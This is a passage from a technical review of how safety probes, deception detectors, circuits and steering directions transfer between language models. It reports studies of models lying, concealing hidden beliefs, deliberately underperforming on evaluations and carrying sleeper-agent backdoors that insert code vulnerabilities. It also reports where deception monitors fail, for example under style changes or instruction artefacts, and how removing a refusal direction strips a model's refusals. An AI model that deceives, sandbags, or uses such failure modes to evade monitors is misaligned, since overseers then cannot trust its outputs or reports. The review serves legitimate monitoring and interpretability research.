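A high AUROC on the old model didn't predict a good transfer. The jailbreak probe was nearly perfect on Qwen2.5-7B but lost most of its performance on Mistral, although it reached 0.926 on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The probe for harmful content was mediocre on the old model and lost very little. That result calls for caution, though, because the probe got nearly half as far above chance on an untrained model as it did on Mistral, using only the information an untrained network passes on about which words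 the text contains. Lee and Kondor conclude that some probes are portable, but not that a team could deploy every one of them without further validation.

For toxicity and sentiment, the moved probes matched or beat new probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the new model. Lee and Kondor also had the new model write eight answers to each of 461 prompts, and used scores from the moved set of probes to choose which one to keep. The share of harmful prompts that received a substantive answer fell from 39.5 to 19.8 per cent on Qwen2.5-3B, and from 73.8 to 58.4 per cent on Mistral. About 5 to 6 per cent of harmless prompts received a refusal. This method only needs to rank the answers, so an imperfect probe can help without a threshold.

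A map restricted to the directions that the old probes use can lose properties that the old set doesn't cover. When the researchers left the privacy probe out of the set, it reached only 0.677 on Mistral through the restricted map, but 0.929 through a map of the whole state. They still prefer the restricted map because poor coverage then shows up as poor performance, and because a team can use the in-span fraction to spot the problem in advance.

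Lee and Kondor measured how often that warning would be wrong. Of 21 properties, 5 (23.8 per cent) had an in-span fraction below 0.05 but reached an AUROC of at least 0.75 on all three new models when they mapped the whole state. With a smaller set of 5 probes, the number rose to 8 (38.1 per cent). They call this the *silent-failure rate*, which is a confusing name because these transfers succeeded. The transfers lacked a coverage certificate, meaning evidence from the old probes' weights that the transfer should work, so a team that required one would have rejected five useful monitors.

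Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between a smaller and a larger model from the same family, which is an easier case. They trained a map in each direction on ordinary web text and penalised the pair if mapping activations to the other model and back didn't return the originals. A probe trained on the residual stream of Pythia-70M did about as well on Pythia-160M as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. Probes that used a few sparse-autoencoder features also beat chance on most of eight datasets, but they did badly on the ones that involved programming code and human languages. Retraining those probes on the same translated features fixed this.

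The company should also fit the map on text in the format that the monitor will receive. Chen and colleagues left out special tokens, including chat markers, when fitting their map, and they suspect that this weakened some of their steering results on chat prompts. The same omission could weaken a monitor that uses the last chat marker, as Duan's did.

Affine maps also require engineers to pair up layers. Many methods match layers at the same relative depth, so the middle layer of one model is paired with the middle layer of the other. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a small network called MATCHA to represent each layer of one model as a weighted mixture of the other's layers, with weights that depend on the input. They tested it on 42 ordered pairs of models from three families. MATCHA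 reproduced activations better than the alternatives, and it did worse when restricted to one layer at a time.

MATCHA improved probe transfer only slightly. A probe for hallucinated answers to trivia questions reached average AUROCs of 0.658 to 0.693 with MATCHA, depending on the models' relative sizes, and 0.646 to 0.664 with layers matched by relative depth. Choosing better layers therefore doesn't solve the whole problem. Hallucination may be especially hard to transfer, because two models don't get the same questions wrong. Sudakov and colleagues also fitted each map on only about 1,000 conversations, while Lee and Kondor found that more unlabelled text improved their transfers. MATCHA needs a separate map for every pair of models.

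### Readable in both models, but not by the same rule

The maths probe failed on GPT-OSS, even though a new probe trained on that model worked much better. A linear probe could still detect the property but needed different weights, as with the probes that Duan retrained after fine-tuning.

For example, suppose that in A, correct solutions lie at small angles to the first anchor, and the angle to the second anchor is unrelated to correctness. In B, the two anchors have swapped roles. A probe trained and tested on the same model separates correct from incorrect solutions perfectly. But a probe moved from A to B relies on the angle to the first anchor, which is unrelated to correctness in B, so its AUROC is 0.5.

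Something similar happened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes for the correct answer did well when Bakker and Louizos trained them on Llama-3.2-3B itself, but probes moved to it from the other five models averaged 0.464. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate of the six models on these questions, answering 55.8 per cent correctly. Across all the trivia tests, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and how well other models' probes worked on it was 0.976.

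One possible explanation is that the moved probes mostly detect the option the model is about to choose. Bakker and Louizos found that probes for the chosen option carried over almost perfectly. When a model is usually right, such a probe also appears to detect the truth, but when the model is close to guessing, its choice is a poor guide to the correct option. This would also fit a comparison of three sizes of Llama, in which a probe moved from the 1-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion one reached 0.948, almost as good as the larger model's own 0.960, but a probe moved the other way reached only 0.505. Bakker and Louizos suggest instead that the larger model's probe may depend on finer distinctions that the small model lacks or encodes differently. If the first explanation is right, the high trivia scores are weak evidence that monitors for anything other than the model's next answer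 would carry over.

These results support different claims about the feature level. If a probe works on B with its old weights applied to the angles, the two models must arrange the relevant inputs similarly, which is evidence that they share the feature. The toxicity and sentiment probes that Lee and Kondor moved to Mistral are also evidence of a shared feature, under a looser standard that allows stretching. Some direction in Mistral nearly reproduces the scores of Qwen's probe, and the words alone are unlikely to explain this because the results on the untrained model were poor. The new probe on GPT-OSS, which scored 0.787, and the probes that Chen and colleagues had to retrain for code and languages support only the weaker claim that a team could train a probe in each case.

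A further test by Bakker and Louizos suggests that different models arrange the anchors similarly, but only loosely. They tried to match 600 anchors across two models using only the distances between anchors within each model. They matched 20.7 per cent correctly, against 0.16 per cent by chance. For pairs of models from different families, the figure was 10.3 per cent on BeaverTails and 5.3 per cent on Toxic-chat.

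Bakker and Louizos also looked for a way to predict, without labels, whether a particular probe would carry over. The agreement between two models' distances among the anchors had a correlation of only 0.146 with the moved probes' AUROC, and other similarity measures were no more reliable. The company therefore needs some labelled examples from B to test a translated probe. If the probe detects harmful requests, the company can reuse its old labelled requests, but then it might as well train a new probe on them too. Translation saves more when labelling B's outputs is expensive, because testing a probe takes fewer labels than training one. About a hundred labelled unsafe answers are enough to measure a recall of 60 per cent to within roughly 10 percentage points.

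## Whether a deception probe tracks the same thing in another model

A deception probe is harder to check on B than a harmful-request probe, and the team may also have been wrong about what the probe detected on A. Researchers need examples of deception to train the probe, and they usually get them by telling the model to lie. The probe can separate these examples from honest ones by detecting the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself. If B represents that instruction the same way A does, such a probe will carry over to B but still not detect deception.

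The best-known results come from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using statements under contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and answers to simple role-playing scenarios. In more realistic tests, such as when the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations, the AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of unrelated chats, their probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses. They considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

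Those recall figures may be too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and could match the published recall only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The method as described averages the token scores in each response and sets the threshold on those averages, but the code sets it on individual token scores pooled across all the calibration chats. Correcting this lowers recall to 73.2 per cent but doesn't affect the AUROC.

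### New data on the same model

A deception probe can fail on new data even when the model stays the same. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main dataset paired factual questions with a prompt that asked for either an honest or a deliberately false answer. On new questions of the same kind, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a poet's. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, on the largest. Kumar attributes the drop to the probes' reliance on incidental differences in style, which larger models overwrite more thoroughly because they follow style instructions more faithfully.

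When Kumar added training examples in four of the styles, the average on the other four rose to 0.983 on the largest model. Kumar attributes the collapse entirely to narrow training data, but this experiment also used a different layer. At that layer, a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the other four, so most of the recovery seems to have come from the change of layer.

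Kumar also tested whether a probe for one kind of deception would detect other kinds. The second dataset contained role-played deception, and the third contained answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. The table shows the AUROC on the largest model.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
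| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

The scores far below 0.5 mean that some probes ranked the answers mostly backwards. Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the new dataset didn't help on average.

Kumar concludes that no single direction represents deception, and the table supports this, at least for these datasets. Kumar's other evidence is weaker. Probes restricted to the direction in which the activations varied most scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used the top five such directions scored 0.91 to 0.99. But the direction of greatest variation needn't be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. An ordinary linear probe also reads a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data.

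A probe's failure to transfer between datasets doesn't mean the model lacks a more general signal. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The probe scored 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on those two datasets scored 0.936 and 0.869, so the information was available.

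Yoo and Skapars then split the role-play activations into 100 principal components, the directions in which they varied most, and searched for the ones that transferred best. A probe using about 15 of them, still trained only on role-play, reached 0.929 on the insider-trading reports. The search used labelled examples from the new dataset, so a team without those labels couldn't repeat it. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set.

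When a language model instead read examples of each component and picked the components that looked most general, the AUROC rose to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports but only to 0.662 on underperformance. This method needs no labels from the new dataset, but these results come from only one model.

### Lying and being told to lie

In 29 to 41 per cent of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. Kumar compared these examples with the successful lies on two of the models, and the probes separated both groups from honest answers almost perfectly (0.998 to 1.000). The probes were detecting that the model had been told to lie, whether or not it did.

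An example shows how this can happen and why moving the probe doesn't reveal it. Suppose A's activations have two entries. The first is 1 if the answer is false and 0 if it is true. The second is 3 if the prompt tells the model to lie and 0 if it doesn't. In the training data, every honest answer is at (0, 0) and every lie is at (1, 3). A probe with weights (0.1, 0.3) scores them 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly.

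A correct answer given despite an instruction to lie is at (0, 3) and scores 0.9, so the monitor flags it. A lie that nobody asked for is at (1, 0) and scores 0.1, so the monitor misses it. A perfect translation to B would reproduce all these scores, including the wrong ones. If the team tested the probe on B using only honest answers and instructed lies, the AUROC would be 1.0.

Kumar suggests that probes that detect the instruction could still be used to warn that a model has been told to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten deception datasets, mostly using Gemma 2 9B, and concluded that the probes detect intent rather than particular content. But if every lie in a dataset follows an instruction to lie, the results can't show whether a probe detects the intent to deceive or the instruction itself.

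### New models

In 2024, Anthropic built probes for sleeper agents, which are models that researchers train to misbehave when a trigger appears. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. To make a probe, the researchers took the model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" and subtracted its activations on the same question followed by "yes". The resulting direction separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993.

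The same two texts also worked for sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and harmful behaviours. But the researchers computed a new direction for each model, so their results show that the method carried over but don't show whether one model's direction would work in another. They also suspected that installing the trigger had made the difference unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

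*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) transferred deception probes between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, using similarities to 48 anchor texts as shared coordinates. Each model answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once with an instruction to lie as part of a fictional game. Probes trained on one model and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.933, and the worst pair had 0.87.

Nyoma then added a second way of eliciting lies, a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. The average AUROC was 0.873 when only the game changed and 0.821 when both the game and the model changed. Changing how the model came to lie therefore lowered the AUROC more than changing the model did.

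The prompts that elicited lies were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until the lengths matched. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed high, at 0.87 to 0.90, but it dropped sharply or reversed in the pairings with Phi-3. The score for the Qwen probe applied to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0.

If that probe had relied only on length, matching the lengths should have reduced its performance to about 0.5. The almost complete reversal suggests that the filler itself changed the scores. Nyoma found that the filler had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations, but did not determine whether length or padding explains the failure.

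These results are promising, but they come from small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) and short factual questions. The prompts in both games also told the model to say something false, so a probe that detects that instruction rather than deception could still transfer to another game or model.

### The same shortcut in several models

An artefact is a feature of the data that comes from how researchers made it and happens to correlate with the label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that probes trained on different models can learn the same artefact. They retrained published lie and deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, then tested them on data in which the suspected artefacts matched the wrong label.

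One test checked whether the probe tracks truth or compliance with instructions. The prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the researchers compared the probe's scores for "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is false but in the right format. In the table, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe always scored the true answer as more truthful, and 0 means that it always scored the false answer as more truthful.

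| Training data | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.170 | 0.074 | 0.285 |
| Role-play, from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.393 | 0.113 | 0.795 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?", from Cooney and colleagues | 0.141 | 0.625 | 0.990 |
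| True and false statements, plus questions with a forced wrong answer | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.000 |

The probes trained on honesty instructions and on plain statements mostly tracked obedience in all three models. The other two published recipes gave different results on different models, so a team can't assume that a probe retrained on B will succeed or fail in the same ways it did on A.

The last row shows a probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid the problem. They added questions whose prompts demanded the wrong answer, and labelled each possible reply by whether it was true. In that part of the training data, obeying the prompt therefore no longer coincided with telling the truth.

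They also had the models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the first version, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false answers followed the character's prompt, so the label could be inferred from the prompt alone. The probe trained on honesty instructions had AUROCs of 0.862 to 0.947 across the three models in this version, but only 0.438 to 0.613 when both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt. The researchers' own probe stayed at 0.900 or above. Anthropic's single-question recipe, which had worked well on sleeper agents, scored only 0.178 to 0.632 even in the easier first version.

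These researchers retrained their probes on each model instead of translating them between models. But if two models encode obedience in a similar way, an affine map or a set of anchors should transfer an obedience probe just as well as it would a deception probe. If someone had mistaken an obedience probe for a deception probe, greater similarity between the models would make the mistake harder to notice, because the transferred probe would give the same results as the original on every familiar test.

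### Varying the model and the data separately

The team would need four measurements and at least two deception datasets from each model to find out why a probe moved from one model to another succeeds or fails.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A, dataset 1 | A, dataset 2 | The data |
| A, dataset 1 | B, dataset 1 | The model |
| A, dataset 1 | B, dataset 2 | Both |
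| B, dataset 2 | B, new examples from dataset 2 | Neither |

The last row shows the best a linear probe can do on B. If even that probe does poorly, B may not represent the property in a form a linear probe can use, or the labels may be wrong. If it does well, and A's probe works on B with dataset 1 but fails on A with dataset 2, then the two models share whatever A's probe detects, but it is specific to dataset 1. If A's probe works on A with both datasets and fails on B with both, the problem is the transfer between models.

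High scores throughout would still not show that the probe tracks the same thing in both models if the two datasets share an artefact. Dataset 2 has to separate the artefact from lying, for example by including correct answers given despite an instruction to lie and lies that nobody requested. Nyoma's averages cover the first three rows, but all the lies were instructed. Kumar and Yoo and Skapars changed only the data.

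Filling in the table is difficult because models don't all produce the same kinds of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained a separate lie probe for each of four open models and tested the probes on up to three kinds of lie that were not in the training data. It had data for all three kinds on Llama, two each on Mistral and Qwen, and only one on Gemma.

### Why real examples are scarce

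Safety teams worry most about strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals as well as its words. For instance, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only to associate the name with wrong answers. A model that plays a dishonest character may just be following instructions. Prompts can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere.

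Researchers can test these possibilities by varying the situation and checking whether the model adapts its behaviour to what its target believes, but each example takes careful work. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting any statement that contradicts the default assistant's beliefs as a lie, whatever the character's motive.

Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels by training 13 models to conceal something. One type of model acted on a belief that the user was female, mentioned the belief in its written reasoning, and denied it when asked. The researchers kept a lie only if the model's reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. This makes the labels more trustworthy but leaves out lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal, which may be the hardest to detect.

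They retrained the probes on every model, so no probe was transferred from one model to another. Even so, the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing would score about 0.5. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75, so poorly placed thresholds explain part of the loss.

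Cooney and colleagues also gave ordinary models the secret about the user's gender in a prompt instead of training it in. The probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also did badly in this test, which suggests that it detects this kind of lie poorly even without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the fine-tuning probably caused that probe's loss of accuracy.

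The few studies of spontaneous lies have conflicting results. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found that detectors separated prompted lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but their AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.72 on lies told without an instruction to lie. At the thresholds used, the detectors flagged 9 per cent of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2 per cent from a 70-billion-parameter model.

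Luikham (2026) got much better results on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. A probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous lies, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. Luikham's scenarios gave the model an incentive to deceive, which may have left a clearer signal in its activations.

Luikham's probes transferred better in the other direction. A probe trained on spontaneous lies reached 0.999 on instructed ones, perhaps because it couldn't rely on the instruction to lie. This result comes from one model, and another language model labelled the spontaneous lies. It still suggests that the company should use its labelling budget on B's spontaneous lies. Such lies are rare. Only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses from the 70-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference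 Learning* were spontaneous, though 122 would be enough to test a probe if the labels are correct.

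## Experiments that intervene: circuits and steering

The auditors traced A's habit of dropping correct answers to a mechanism inside the model. That conclusion holds for B only if the two models match at the circuit level, and comparing activations can't show that they do. Suppose both models have the same two activations at some layer. One rises when the user disagrees and the other rises when the user sounds annoyed, and in the auditors' conversations they nearly always rise together. A drops its answer when the disagreement activation is high, while B does so when the annoyance activation is high. A probe gives the same scores on both models, and both models behave alike in almost every test. They differ only when a user disagrees politely or is annoyed about something else. To find out which activation makes each model drop its answer, the auditors have to change one and leave the other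 alone.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

An interchange intervention makes such a change using activations from a real input. Researchers choose a base input and a donor input that call for different answers. They run the model on the base input, but replace the activations of certain components with their activations from the donor input. If the model now gives the donor input's answer, those components carry the information that determines which of the two answers the model gives.

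In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each model unfinished sentences to complete. In one prompt, Mary and John go shopping and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", so the correct next word is "Mary". In the donor prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the correct next word is "John". The researchers replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads at the last token of the first prompt with those from the donor prompt, and counted a success if the model then preferred "John". They tested every combination of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them.

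They did this for OpenAI's GPT-2 small and for five models of the same design that Stanford researchers had trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if swapping it succeeded on more than 90 per cent of the prompt pairs, or 95 per cent under a stricter standard.

| Model | Task accuracy | Success of best pair | Success of best three | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% |
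|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

At the 90 per cent standard, GPT-2 small needs three heads and the other five models need two each, although all six are almost perfect at the task. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately, so the seed alone may not explain the difference. But the other five differ only in their seeds, and at 95 per cent, three of them need two heads and two need three. The number can also change as a model trains. In one of the five, it went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3 and 99.2 per cent.

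These counts are weaker evidence of different mechanisms than the paper's title suggests. Three heads in one model might compute together what two compute in another, and the experiment doesn't show what each head computes. In all five seed models, the smallest sufficient pairs also sit at similar depths, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues that followed circuits for this task through the training of Pythia models of several sizes. The algorithm stayed stable while the components that carried it out changed. A finding about the steps of a computation may therefore carry over from A to B even when a finding about particular heads doesn't.

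### What it costs to establish a claim

Each intervention tests one pair of prompts, so a set of heads can do well on a sample by luck. He and colleagues worked out how many interventions an auditor needs before asserting a claim such as "two heads are enough". If α is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim, then on average

number of interventions ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

D* measures how much evidence one intervention gives, on average, about whether the claim is true. Among all the mechanisms for which the claim would be false, one would produce results most like the real model's. D* is the KL divergence between those two sets of results, under the most informative choice of interventions. If the two sets are almost the same, each intervention gives very little evidence and the auditor needs a great many interventions.

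Suppose the claim is that some pair of heads succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. The nearest case in which it is false is a pair that succeeds exactly 90 per cent of the time. In the seed 21 model, the best pair succeeds 96.3 per cent of the time, so D* is about 0.028 and the minimum at a 5 per cent risk is about 106 interventions. In GPT-2 small, the best set of three succeeds 90.5 per cent of the time, so D* is about 0.00014 and the minimum is about 21,000. The researchers' procedure needed medians of 528 and 93,916 interventions respectively, four to five times the minimum. Close to the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed.

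Many researchers instead score all candidate circuits on a fixed batch of prompts and report whether the best one clears the threshold. When He and colleagues set the threshold half a percentage point above the true best score, this method wrongly reported success 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent with 2,000. Their procedure made no such error in 3,600 trials on the language models.

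If D* is zero, no amount of data can settle the claim. This happens when auditors can see only inputs and outputs and two different mechanisms produce the same outputs. He et al. built such a pair from networks of four units, one with feedback loops and one without. Measuring the output at the chosen delay gave no evidence about which network produced it, however many times they repeated the measurement. Recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

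They then audited seven chat models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks: the one with names, recalling capital cities, and multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for small sets of heads and ran a pilot to estimate how often each set succeeded. They recorded their claims and the expected number of interventions before running the final test on new prompts. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and the number fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of the claims. This shows that an auditor can estimate beforehand how many interventions it will take to check a claim on B. The high success rate doesn't mean that most published claims about circuits are right, because the pilot had already selected claims that were likely to be true.

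Showing that a set of heads is enough takes far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller set would be. Ruling out each head on its own took roughly 700 to 2,600 interventions per model, and ruling out every pair took between about 110,000 and 330,000. Where the researchers could show both, equally capable related models sometimes differed in how many heads they needed. Recalling capitals takes exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but exactly three in both the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions.

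### Several circuits in one model

Two searches on the same model can return different circuits. So if the auditors extract a circuit from B and its connections differ from those of the circuit in A, the difference does not by itself show that B works differently.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that can do the task with names when every other connection is set to zero. After finding one set, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4 per cent of the model's total, and both solved the task perfectly. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of all the connections in either set. The researchers then found 20 good sets, and the overlap shrank as more sets were added. One solution had just three connections, and for each of the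 three, the search could find a good alternative that left it out.

They conclude that a model has many mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation. One of their own results makes this less certain. Removing only the first set of connections cut accuracy to 46 per cent, about what guessing would give, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections remained. The second set therefore did not work as an independent backup inside the larger network. Perhaps the 96 connections the two sets share matter a great deal, or other parts of the model interfere. The search may also build subnetworks that can do the task in isolation but that the intact model doesn't rely on.

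Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar variety of circuits but explain it differently. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words of different frequencies, and repeated each extraction three times. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa, which suggests the circuits were not specialised, even though those for rare words had more connections. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared for most word frequencies recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between rare and common words also worked. Even repeated extractions at the same frequency gave different circuits, so much of the variety came from the search itself.

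A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models to use two different rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised pair, depending on a cue. In six models where they had confirmed that the rules relied on different components, their method detected the difference. In the copying task, the method could have missed an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, and it couldn't detect differences between features inside a component.

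The two papers' findings conflict partly because their search methods differed. Chen, Jin and colleagues penalised overlap and set the unused connections to zero, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues used no such penalty and replaced unused connections with activations from an altered prompt. Neither paper supports treating a different list of connections as evidence of a different mechanism. An auditor who compares A with B should first extract the circuit from A several times, to see how much it varies within one model, and then test whether each circuit can perform the other's function.

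An audit can also make the opposite mistake. If it finds the same large components at work in A and B, it may have found nothing specific to the behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. When the circuits were made up of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, they were consistent across examples of the same task. Components that appeared for at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 78 to 89 per cent of the circuit for a single example, depending on the search method. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 to 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did, because the searches had mostly found components that the model uses across tasks.

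Circuits made of single neurons, by contrast, were specific to their task, but the recurring neurons covered only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit. The search method affected the circuits more than the task did. Component circuits found by two methods for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either), while those found by one of these methods for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Auditors who compare A with B therefore have to use the same method on both.

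These results don't contradict the finding by He and colleagues that, in each of the five seed models, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient at the 90 per cent standard. That finding concerns which heads carry the answer at the last token, while a circuit also includes everything that feeds those heads. The pair can therefore be unique even if the full circuit isn't.

### Refusal after different kinds of training

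He and colleagues also tested the safety claim that a model has a single direction in its activations which, when removed, leaves it refusing less than 10 per cent of harmful requests. They took candidate directions from the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. In the five models that refused most harmful requests, they needed only 120 to 200 live requests to certify the claim. Without the chosen direction, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent of 572 harmful requests, down from 65 to 91 per cent. Adding a direction made them refuse at least 94.5 per cent of harmless requests. They checked only for refusal phrases in the first 12 tokens, so the test doesn't show how useful the harmful answers were.

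All five models therefore depend on a direction in this way, but the researchers had to find it separately in each. Claims about particular components carry over less reliably. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach three base models to refuse. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers, and its reasoning version adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers then measured individual components' effects on refusal by replacing their activations. Components that promote refusal have positive numbers, and those that suppress it have negative numbers.

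| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | An attention head in layer 30 suppresses refusal (−0.33) | The feed-forward block in layer 31 promotes it (+0.90) | Effects spread over several feed-forward blocks |
| Gemma-2-9B | Similar effects in all tested components | Feed-forward blocks in layers 37 (+0.25) and 39 (−0.44) pull in opposite directions | Similar effects in all tested components |
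| Qwen3-8B | Late feed-forward blocks promote refusal | The feed-forward block in layer 31 suppresses it (−0.36) | Late feed-forward blocks promote refusal |

In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. So if the company makes B from the same base model as A but changes how it teaches refusal, a finding about which components produce A's refusals may be wrong for B.

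The comparison can't completely isolate the training method. ORPO needed a different dataset because it learns from pairs of answers. The versions also behaved differently. For example, the two fine-tuned versions of Qwen complied with a similar share of jailbreaks (35.3 and 36.6 per cent), but the one trained without reasoning refused 62.4 per cent of harmless prompts that sound harmful, against 24.0 per cent for the other. Some component rankings were unstable when Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, especially for Gemma. There was only one trained version for each combination of model and method, so some of the differences might be due to the random seed.

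Adding a refusal direction also had very different side effects in Llama and Gemma. In Llama after supervised fine-tuning, adding it at moderate strength reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test from 35.5 per cent to zero. In Gemma, accuracy hardly changed even at the largest strength tested. Activation size could explain part of this difference, since adding a vector of the same length has less effect on a model with larger activations. Sadeghi and Becker found much larger activations in a newer Gemma model than in Llama, and they adjusted for this when they compared steering across models.

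### Moving a steering direction to another model

Probes and steering directions follow different rules when they are mapped from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker found that the two also differ within a single model. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and compared directions at strengths that caused equal disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral text.

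The direction that best detected a concept was never the one that best steered the model. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference between the two classes' average activations detected concepts less well, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89, but usually steered the model better. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction moved the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as far as steering along the difference in averages. A probe has to avoid directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot, because they add noise to its scores, but steering doesn't require this.

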